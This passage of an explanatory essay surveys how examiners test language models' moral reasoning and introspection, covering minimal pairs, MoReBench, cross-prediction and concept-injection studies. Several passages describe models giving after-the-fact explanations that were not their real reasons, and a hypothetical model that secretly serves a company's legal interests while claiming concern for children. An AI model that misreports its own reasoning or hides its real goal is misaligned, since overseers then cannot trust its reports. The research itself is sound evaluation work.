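Their last challenge is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, such as medicine and business, and a language model can write from many incompatible moral standpoints without holding any of them. The group does not think a clever test can solve this, and suggests an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. May, giving his own judgment rather than a test result, does not believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

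### A minimal pair

A minimal pair is two versions of a question that differ in one respect. The examiner can make one from Tom's case by replacing "his glasses" with "his wedding ring". This reverses the answer, because a missing ring endangers nobody, so Mara has no good reason to break her brother's confidence.

For a second pair, the examiner changes almost every word and keeps the morally relevant facts:

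*Piotr's eyesight is extremely poor, and his job is taking children to school by coach. In private, he lets his sister Ewa know that he now works without spectacles. He won't inform the company. Ought she to?*

The answer should still be yes. A model that goes by the wording will tend to treat the ring version like the original and Piotr's version as something new, which is the wrong way round. There are four possible patterns:

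| Glasses replaced by ring | Tom's case reworded as Piotr's | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | Verdict stays the same | The model may be responding to the danger. |
| Verdict stays the same | Verdict stays the same | The model is applying a fixed rule, such as "always keep a confidence", or always gives the same answer. |
| Verdict changes | Verdict changes | The model reacts to changes in the text whether or not they matter, or is answering at random. |
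| Verdict stays the same | Verdict changes | The model responds to the wording and overlooks the danger. |

The direction of the change also matters, because a model that would report the missing ring but not the missing glasses shows the pattern in the first row even though its answers are all wrong.

A model that answers yes or no at random has a one in eight chance of getting all three answers right (yes for the glasses, no for the ring and yes for Piotr). Its chance of doing so on ten separate sets of three questions is (1/8)<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a billion. The examiner should also ask each question many times, because a model's output usually includes some randomness and a single change of verdict may mean nothing.

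A perfect score on these three questions does not prove that the model has the right reason. It might have learned that "without glasses" and "school" usually go with warnings. The examiner can test for this by adding that Tom has switched to contact lenses. The word "glasses" is still there but the danger is gone, so a model that follows the association will still recommend reporting him. A really good answer to the original question would mention the possibility of contact lenses without prompting.

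### Paraphrases and rising stakes in nine models

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, describes a larger version of this test on nine models, several of them from 2026. The models played software agents in three situations. In the first, an engineer asks the agent to intervene in a developing chemical leak, but the agent's instructions are to wait for approval. In the second, the agent can recommend a costlier plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks what data it collects, and the agent can answer directly or send a link to the privacy policy.

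The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each situation and raised the stakes in five steps. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model and recorded the share of runs, *p*, in which the model took a particular action. They also wrote versions in which extra facts settled what the model should do, such as a manager giving permission to intervene.

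They measured four properties:

- **Stability** is high when *p* varies little between paraphrases at the same stakes.
- **Monotonicity** is high when *p* moves in one direction, or stays put, as the stakes rise. It is the net change from the lowest stakes to the highest, divided by the total movement along the way.
- **Decisiveness** is 1 − 4 × the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across the five levels, so it is 0 if the model always behaves like a fair coin.
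- **Pareto viability** is 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of runs in which the model picks the option that everyone affected prefers and every authority permits.

Suppose an agent recommends the costlier plan in 90%, 70%, 80%, 30% and 10% of runs as the price rises. The net change is 80 points and the total movement is 20 + 10 + 50 + 20 = 100 points, so monotonicity is 0.8 before a correction for sampling noise. Decisiveness is 1 − 4 × 0.152, or about 0.39, because the agent is unpredictable at the middle prices. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four measures, so a zero on any one makes it zero.

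The models usually responded sensibly to the stakes. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and situation had monotonicity below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the costlier plan in 96% of runs when it would add a trivial amount to the bill, but in 2% when it would take half the customer's pension.

The models responded much worse to changes in wording. At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases of the same situation. The largest difference was 97 points for GPT-5.4, and more than 50 points for eight of the nine models. Some of this sensitivity might be reasonable, because a paraphrase of a whole situation may accidentally stress one fact more than another, but it's hard to believe that this explains a change from almost never to almost always.

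Good results in one situation didn't carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the question about data, where six of the nine models were close to chance. The researchers say three situations are too few to rank the models, but they do show that an examiner learns very little from testing one wording of one dilemma.

Older models show a similar weakness. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that subtle changes to the labels in a prompt altered conclusions about models' moral preferences. The scenarios came from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident.

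### Noticing what matters

The questions about Tom give the model all the important facts in a few lines. In ordinary life, someone has to find those facts first. Kilov and colleagues give the example of coming across an injured person in the street, where we notice the injury at once and ignore the lighting and the day of the week. They call this ability moral sensitivity.

In the study, six models, all now superseded, and members of the public each had to identify the relevant features of a scenario, divide 100 points among those features by importance, explain why each one matters, combine these reasons into a judgment, and say what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of these five dimensions.

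The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published papers. The second used 12 true-to-life stories from an unpublished collection. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language from these stories but left in plenty of irrelevant detail. The table counts the models whose answers were significantly better or worse than the public's.

| Dimension | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
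|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | 4 of 6 better | 3 of 6 worse |
| Weighting them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Explaining why they matter | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching a clear judgment | 1 better | No difference |
| Recognising missing information | 4 better | Gemini 1.5 Flash better |

Kilov and colleagues call the change a "striking reversal". The sizes of the differences are less striking. The researchers gave each system a strength *β*, with the public's answers set at zero, so that assessors prefer a system's answer to the public's with probability

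1 / (1 + e<sup>−*β*</sup>)

On identifying relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's strength fell from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35 in the second, so assessors would prefer its answer about 53% of the time in the first and 41% in the second. GPT-4o was the best model on the published scenarios, with a strength of 0.33, or about 58%, but it did not differ significantly from the public on the new ones.

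The human answers were also better than typical, because several people answered each scenario and the researchers kept only the best response. New people wrote the answers for the second experiment, so every model would look worse if this group happened to write better ones. The new scenarios also differed from the old in at least two ways, being both unpublished and noisy, so the drop could reflect lost familiarity, difficulty in finding the relevant facts, or both.

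It is also uncertain how well the assessors could recognise good moral reasoning. In the second experiment, professional philosophers' answers did no better than the public's on any dimension. This may be because philosophers are no better at everyday dilemmas, or because the assessors, who were also members of the public, preferred answers that sounded like their own. The researchers acknowledge that differences in style between people and models could have influenced the choices.

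*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of irrelevant detail more directly, on eight newer models. Its MORPH-1K dataset pairs clean scenarios with noisy versions, which include irrelevant detail. The researchers asked each model to list the morally relevant features of both versions, then compared the lists using an embedding, which turns text into numbers so that a program can measure similarity of meaning. Noise often changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

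This counts against the idea that irrelevant detail alone distracts current models. But it doesn't show that they find the right features, because the test compares each model with itself. A model that overlooks Tom's eyesight in both versions would look stable. A general measure of similarity could also miss that one crucial item was dropped from a long list.

### Scoring the reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) presents MoReBench, a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas that is the most detailed attempt so far to mark a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. In 58.6% of the dilemmas the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to act itself, for instance as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Many of the dilemmas come from previously published datasets, so a model may have seen them before, though not the marking scheme.

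The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write a rubric for each dilemma, with at least 20 specific criteria. A second expert reviewed each rubric. The 23,018 criteria are each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A rubric for Tom's case might give +3 for recognising the danger to the children, +2 for considering whether Mara could first persuade him to wear his glasses, and −3 for advising her to blackmail him.

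The criteria fall into five groups. The table gives the average share of criteria that 14 models satisfied on the 500 dilemmas used so far, as graded by another model. The researchers are keeping the remaining 500 dilemmas private to limit contamination.

| Group of criteria | Average satisfied | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1–69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1–71.0% |
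| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9% | 26.9–65.1% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% | 27.0–71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0–85.5% |

The paper's text gives lower averages in places, including 41.5% for weighing considerations, but its figures for the individual models average 47.9%. Either way, the models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at anything else. This is partly because avoiding something takes less reasoning, since even an empty response would meet any criterion that only forbids bad advice.

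In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, weighing the considerations involves seeing how they are connected. Relying on the tutor could weaken students' independent thinking, which could make them lose games at an upcoming tournament. GPT-5-mini made that connection, but Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't. Both models could presumably have stated each point separately, so this is a small example of synthesis as well as moral reasoning.

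These scores are for the models' chains of thought. Developers of closed models usually release only summaries of these, so Gemini's low scores may partly reflect what the summaries left out. In several model families, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The scores for the chains of thought were also only loosely related to those for the final answers, so an examiner using a rubric may judge a model differently depending on which of the two they mark.

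MoReBench scores had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. *MOREBENCH* takes this as a sign that moral reasoning is a distinct ability. But there were too few models to rule out a moderate correlation, and differences in how much each model writes could hide one.

### The objection that there is no ground truth

An examiner can mark an arithmetic problem because it has a correct answer. If moral questions have no correct answers, a moral test may have nothing to measure.

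Snoswell and colleagues base the objection on a claim from the political philosopher John Rawls, that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions even after thinking carefully. This claim is weaker than the view, held by some philosophers, that there are no moral facts. Snoswell and colleagues think it is true of most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Even if such a problem has a correct answer, the examiner has no agreed way to find it.

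Taking a vote doesn't help. Different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and Snoswell and colleagues point out that the combined judgment may not even be coherent. Suppose three people consider Tom's case:

| | Are the children in serious danger? | Does serious danger justify breaking a confidence? | Should Mara tell the employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
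| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's view is consistent. But the majority believes that the children are in danger, that danger justifies telling, and that Mara should not tell. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would get full marks even though its answers contradict each other.

Snoswell and colleagues make an important exception for extreme cases. Hardly anyone would seriously defend torturing a child for fun. An examiner can use cases like this, but their answers appear most often in the training text, so they make poor depth probes.

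There are three common replies to the objection: score the reasons, require consistency, or accept more than one answer.

### Scoring reasons and the author's ethics

People who disagree about a verdict may still agree on what a good argument has to consider. Ben wants Mara to keep quiet, but he can admit that an answer that never mentions the children is bad. An examiner can therefore grade the argument without deciding which verdict is right.

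MoReBench tested whether its rubrics favor one conclusion over another. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for one conclusion, and other experts wrote strong arguments for the opposite one. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rubrics also distinguished between arguments that experts deliberately wrote to be weak, middling or strong. Together, these results are good evidence that the rubrics don't simply reward one side.

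But a rubric can be fair to both verdicts and still reflect its authors' ethics. Someone has to decide which considerations deserve +3 and which to leave out. Suppose a respondent thinks Mara's obligations to her family matter most. Even a thoughtful answer from that respondent will get a low mark under a rubric with ten criteria on public safety and one on loyalty. About 83% of the MoReBench experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. A second reviewer helps to correct one person's quirks but probably not assumptions that both reviewers share.

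The researchers partly address this with a separate set of 150 dilemmas, in which the model must reason within a named moral theory. The rubric measures how well the model applies the theory, not whether the theory is right. Models averaged 65.9% on Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% on Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges each act by the happiness it produces. They did worse on Aristotle's ethics of character (58.0%) and on Gauthier's theory that morality consists of rules self-interested people would agree to (56.7%). Naming the theory makes the examiner's moral assumptions explicit, which is an improvement, but all the theories are Western.

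Scoring reasons also raises the facsimile problem again, because a model can recite considerations as easily as a verdict, and a long rubric rewards long lists. A good reason also doesn't show that the model acted on it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from the group behind the Kilov study, cites an experiment in which models tended to appeal to duties when they reasoned before giving a verdict, but to consequences when they explained it afterwards. At least some of the later explanations were probably not the reasoning behind the verdict. Another study it cites found that the general values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed explained only 1 to 10% of the variation in their judgments of particular cases, compared with 17 to 38% for people. Both models are old, and the gap may be smaller now.

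### Requiring consistency

Minimal pairs deal with this better, because they test the model's behavior instead of its descriptions of itself. They also don't seem to require the examiner to know the correct verdict, only that changing Tom's name to Piotr should make no difference.

But someone must decide which changes make no difference. Piotr still confides in a sister. If he confided in a stranger on a train, a strict utilitarian might consider the change irrelevant, while someone who believes in special duties to family would consider it important. The examiner can't call a change of verdict inconsistent without taking a side in that dispute. Changing only names and punctuation avoids the problem, but would reveal little about moral reasoning. Libert and colleagues concede that their own versions with a settled answer contain contestable judgments about who has legitimate authority.

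Consistency also does not distinguish between opposite policies. On the question about data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the customer the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference and withheld them in 85 to 90% of runs. Their overall scores were 0.81 and 0.80. Libert and colleagues designed the measure to test whether a model has a coherent policy without judging the policy's content.

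The same method can give a high score to a model that never changes its answer, because such a model is perfectly stable, monotonic and decisive. Only the versions with a settled answer can reveal the problem. In one of them, the legal team tells the agent that its documents contain errors, and the customer asks for the link instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes insisted on giving the details anyway. The researchers warn that training models to score well might make them more rigid, and recommend using the measures only for evaluation.

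### Accepting several defensible answers

Another approach is to mark an answer wrong only if no reasonable person would give it. Snoswell and colleagues propose judging models the way people in a diverse society judge one another. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them and treats similar cases alike, and any mistakes it makes are understandable. People can then predict what it will do and cooperate with it, even when they disagree with it.

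It is hard to decide how wide the range of acceptable verdicts should be. If it is narrow, the examiner's own opinion becomes the standard again, and if it includes every answer, the verdict provides no information. A model could also stay within the range without having a settled view, by giving a different acceptable verdict each time.

Combining verdicts on matched cases helps. If the examiner accepts either answer to the question about Tom's glasses, out of respect for people like Ben, and either answer to the question about his ring, one of the four possible combinations is still indefensible. No plausible view of loyalty or safety supports reporting the ring while keeping quiet about the glasses. This test assumes very little about ethics, but it is weak. A model that answers at random will avoid the bad combination three times out of four, and will avoid it in all of ten separate pairs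 about 6% of the time. The examiner therefore needs either many pairs or stronger assumptions about ethics.

A model can pass all these tests and still reason badly. Suppose a model's only goal is to protect companies from lawsuits. It tells Mara to report the glasses because an accident would be expensive, and to keep quiet about the ring because no one is likely to sue over it. Its advice stays the same when Tom is renamed Piotr. Its verdicts are correct, consistent and easy to defend, and if its training data included enough ethics, it may also write movingly about the children.

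To expose it, the examiner has to separate the two considerations, for example by adding that the law protects the company from any claim. The children are in the same danger as before, but the model now tells Mara to keep her brother's secret. Even then, the pair of cases shows only which consideration the model follows. To mark the model down, the examiner has to make the moral judgment that children's safety matters more than a company's legal costs, though few people would dispute it.

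## Self-understanding as distinct from facts about AI

If an examiner asked the model that protects companies from lawsuits why Mara should report Tom, the model might falsely reply that it was worried about the children. The examiner could not tell from the reply alone that it was false.

A model's true statement about itself can be weak evidence of self-understanding. Most language models use a network design called the transformer, and many will say so when asked. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may have learned to say this in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

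Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and added that it had read the poem aloud several times. It had no way to read anything aloud, so it was presumably repeating what human poets say about their work.

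### Four kinds of self-report

Correct statements about oneself can have very different origins:

| Kind of report | Example | Where a correct answer might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Stored self-description | "I am a transformer." | A sentence in the training data |
| Prediction of one's own behaviour | "I would continue this series with an even number." | Working out the answer internally, or knowing how models usually behave |
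| Knowledge of a learned preference | "I care more about quiet than about floor area." | The preference itself, or a description that the model learned alongside it |
| Introspection | "The idea of bread has just appeared in my processing." | The internal state that the report describes |

Introspection here means a report on the model's own internal state that is accurate and caused by that state. A prediction or a reported preference may involve introspection, but either can be correct without it.

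The wording of a model's statement about itself doesn't show whether it reflects self-understanding or facts available to others. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I am bad at three-digit multiplication". If developers gave the model a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication, another model could reach the same conclusion by reading that feedback. If they gave it none, the model might have learned about its weakness by introspection.

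### Cross-prediction

Binder and colleagues were looking for privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same record of its behaviour lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You know whether you are hungry without watching what you do, while other people have to infer it from your behaviour.

The researchers' cross-prediction test asks whether model A predicts its own behaviour better than model B does, when B has studied A's behaviour. The models are now old, but later work still builds on the design:

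1. The researchers gave A many prompts and recorded a property of each answer, such as its second character or whether it was an even number.
2. They fine-tuned A on about 30,000 questions about these properties, such as "What would be the second character of your response?"
3. They fine-tuned B on the same number and mix of questions, with A's behaviour as the correct answers.
4. They tested both models on questions about A from datasets that neither had trained on. Neither could write out any steps.

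They asked about a property because a model asked for its full answer could ignore the hypothetical wording and simply respond to the prompt.

| Model predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable overall. More training did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

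Binder and colleagues then changed how GPT-4o behaved by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the training questions were about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was not relying on a fixed self-description, which would have kept matching the old behaviour.

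The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. If asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", a model would first produce "Fuji" internally and then extract the "u". This is a two-hop problem like the one about Russ's spouse, except that the bridge is the model's own answer.

Self-simulation would explain why the models failed on longer answers. They couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review, probably because they couldn't compose a whole story or review internally before answering. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user's hints or doubts. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Even when self-simulation works, the examiner learns what the model would say but not why it would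 say it.

### The similarity objection

Model B may predict A poorly because the two models are very different, not because A has privileged access to itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that A predicts itself with 48% accuracy, a near-copy of A predicts it with 46%, and a very different model with 32%. Similarity would then account for 14 points of A's 16-point advantage over the very different model.

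Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for such an effect in models' judgments about language, without fine-tuning the models to predict themselves. A researcher can measure how much more probable a model makes "The keys to the cabinet are missing" than "The keys to the cabinet is missing", and can also ask the model which sentence is better. If the model's answers draw on its own knowledge, they should match its own probabilities more closely than they match a similar model's.

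A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but they did not match its own probabilities substantially better than those of similar models. This was also true of models with more than 70 billion parameters.

Binder and colleagues used different tasks and trained their models to predict themselves, so this doesn't refute their findings. But it shows that their test needs a comparison model much more similar to A than GPT-4o is to Llama. The experiment on changed behaviour partly meets this need, because it compares a model with its own earlier version.

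A near-copy's success at predicting A would also be hard to interpret, because the copy could work out its own answer, which would usually match A's. Its success would show that A has no exclusive information about itself, but A might still have reached its prediction by simulating itself.

### Reporting trained-in preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report what drives their decisions, which is closer to asking why. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini invented preferences through fine-tuning. Each of 100 characters made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. A program gave each attribute a random weight *w* between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher total

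w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>x<sub>3</sub> + w<sub>4</sub>x<sub>4</sub> + w<sub>5</sub>x<sub>5</sub>

where each *x* is the option's value on that attribute, on a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area, 50 for ceiling height and 0 for everything else, and each attribute is scaled from 0 to 1. A large condo with high ceilings (0.9 and 0.8) scores −72 + 40 = −32. A small one with low ceilings (0.2 and 0.3) scores −16 + 15 = −1, which is higher, so Macbeth chooses it.

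The models trained on 50 choices for each character, or 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the training data. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated its weights from them. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the weights in use. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. "Untrained" means the same model before it learned the preferences. "With practice" means after further fine-tuning on correct reports about other characters.

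| Model | Untrained | Trained on choices | With practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .10 | .54 | .74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −.01 | .50 | .75 |

A correlation of .54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights (.54<sup>2</sup> ≈ .29), so they were informative but far from exact. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people on a similar task is about .80.

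Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them from common sense. Most people like high ceilings, for example, but Macbeth was just as likely to dislike them. The untrained models could rely only on common sense, and they scored close to zero. The trained models also could not work out their preferences by rereading their choices, because they made the choices and reported the preferences in separate conversations.

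Practice also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. The correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of this gain may come from learning how to answer, for example that a dislike calls for a negative number.

### Whether the report depends on the preference

A model could pass this test without examining how it decides. When it learned to choose small condos for Macbeth, it may also have learned the statement "Macbeth likes small condos", which it could later retrieve when asked. The models in *Connecting the Dots* did something similar when they inferred a coin's bias from scattered examples, and that bias is not a fact about the models. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have led models to report the weights correctly without introspection.

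A model's report about its own state can be accurate and still be one that would stay the same if the state changed, because training produced the report and the state separately. Researchers call this problem causal bypassing.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference inside the network. They repeated the training with Qwen3-32B, an open model, and saved copies along the way. In an early copy, the correlation between the model's choices and the intended weights was already .82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only .25. In a later copy, these correlations were .92 and .83. The model learned to act on the preferences well before it could report them, and it learned to report them without any training in reporting.

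The researchers then taught new characters to both copies, using small add-on sets of parameters, and kept 32 matched pairs in which both versions chose well but only the one built on the later copy reported accurately. They scored how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two sets of scores. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

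Reporting relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups, but choosing relied most on that layer only in the accurate reporters, and on layer 49 in the others. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate report requires the preference to be in an early enough layer for the model's existing machinery for describing things to reach it. They tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which normally reported badly. When they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which kept the preferences out of the later ones, its reports became much more accurate.

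This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices draw on some of the same stored information, but that information could still be a fact about Macbeth that the model looks up for both tasks. The similarity scores of the two groups also overlapped, so the method can't yet establish whether any particular model's report is sound.

To adapt the method to moral questions, an examiner could have a model judge many versions of Tom's case that vary the danger to the children, how close Mara is to her brother and how much the employer would have to pay. The examiner would estimate the weight the model gives each factor, then ask it in a new conversation to report those weights. Because the weights would not be random, the model could do fairly well by guessing those typical of most models, so the examiner should also ask a similar model to guess the first one's weights.

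### Concept injection

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, took a more direct approach. He changed a model's internal state and checked whether its reports changed to match. For a report to demonstrate what he calls introspective awareness, it has to meet four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report depends on the state it describes, so a different state would lead to a different report.
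- **Internality:** this influence runs inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model that rereads its strange replies and concludes that something is wrong with it does not meet this criterion.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state before it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word is now the most likely one.

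Concept injection works as follows:

1. The researcher asks the model to "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it replies. He subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. The resulting list of numbers, called a concept vector, represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, he explains to the model that he can inject thoughts into its activations. He asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
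3. On injection trials, he multiplies the concept vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations in one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials he adds nothing.
4. A second model grades the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, says that there is an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept.

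Requiring the model to report the injected thought before mentioning it tests for internality, meaning that the report doesn't depend on the model reading its own output. In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept "amphitheaters" into a late layer. Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that the word was odd, so it may just have noticed a strange word in its own reply.

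The yes-or-no question indirectly tests metacognitive representation. An urge to say "bread" does not by itself indicate whether anything unusual is present. Lindsey acknowledges that he has not demonstrated metacognitive representation directly.

The experiments used nine Claude models, all now old, and a list of 50 concepts. The best two models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and less often at other settings. In one trial with "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Weak injections often went unnoticed, while very strong ones made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

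In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an irrelevant word, "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that, without asking about injected thoughts. The model normally called the word an accident. When he injected the bread vector into its activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the model must have been using some trace of its earlier internal state.

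### Why hits need false alarms

A success rate of 20% means little without the false-alarm rate, which is how often the model reports an injected thought when there is none. A model that always answers "yes" would score 100%, and one that answers "yes" in a random fifth of trials would score about 20%.

The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a one in 20 chance of the same result, so the true rate could be slightly above zero, but it is very unlikely to be near 20%. Some versions that Anthropic had fine-tuned to avoid refusing requests raised many false alarms. Base models generally did too, and none scored above zero after Lindsey subtracted false alarms from correct identifications.

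Hits can be misleading. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 a vaguer question, whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of 50 injection trials and in 20% of trials without an injection. Only two of the 50 replies in the injection trials suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

Control trials without an injection can't reveal whether an injection pushes the model towards "yes" whatever the question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Other models seem to have this bias. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hahami and colleagues in which a general shift towards "yes" explained part of the apparent detection. Models still had some success when they had to say which of ten sentences the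 injection had affected.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) distinguishes between noticing a change, locating it and naming the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can notice that something has changed without reliably identifying what it was. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests models that accept pictures, which could also mistake an injected concept for something in the picture. After an injection, a model has to report it, name the concept and not claim that the concept is visible in the picture. Failing at any of these could lower a combined score, so the study also reports detection and false claims of seeing the concept.

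### Whether self-knowledge must be privileged

Comșa and Shanahan count a model's self-report as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. They call this definition lightweight because it doesn't require the model to observe its state directly. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A model can't read this setting, but it can write a sentence, judge how wild the sentence is and infer whether the temperature was high or low. The temperature affected the report through the sentence, so a correct answer counts as introspection. Gemini's account of writing its poem does not qualify, because it most likely imitates human accounts.

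Their definition has some support from theories of the human mind. Some philosophers and psychologists think that people learn about their own minds largely as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He correctly says he has a fever. His temperature caused his report, but he only read an instrument that anyone could have read.

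Under one proposal, introspection must give a model more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same or less computation. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with full access to a network could, in principle, work out everything about it.

They also repeated the temperature test on four models from OpenAI and Google. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when asked for a "factual" one, a low temperature, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging that of other models. Accuracy was no better than chance in either case, so the comparison could hardly have revealed an advantage. The stronger result is that the reports were inaccurate, since even the lightweight definition requires accuracy.

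An examiner's choice of definition depends on the purpose of the question. There is little reason to ask a model about itself if a second model can get the same information by reading the first one's output. Privileged access is therefore the more useful standard for self-reports that nobody else can easily check. Lindsey's criteria fall between the two definitions. The internality criterion rules out inferring the temperature from a finished sentence, but none of the four criteria requires a comparison with an outside observer.

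### Introspection or a general alarm

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary but not enough for introspection. They argue that the model must also represent its own state as a state, as in "my normal processing has changed". A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever activation values got too large. It would correctly detect many injections without representing what it was detecting.

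Singh and colleagues first examined tests in which a model has to predict labels that researchers derive from its activations. In one test, the prompt contains a false statement that conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Researchers assign the internal strength of each of the two conflicting beliefs to one of three levels, and the model has to predict those levels. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the network's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It matched or beat the models' own predictions, so success on this test is not evidence of privileged access. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier scored 57% and 50% on the two beliefs, against the model's 48% and 42%.

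Concept injection is harder to dismiss in this way, because nothing in the prompt reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues instead question what the model is detecting. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some hits and few false alarms, but they often labelled these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two interventions apart.

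The second result is better evidence, because a model with only two options might reasonably choose "injection" for anything strange. Both results are consistent with the models detecting something unusual without knowing its source. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also concede that a model could represent its own state without knowing where that state came from, so failing their test doesn't rule out introspection.

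### Mechanisms inside the network

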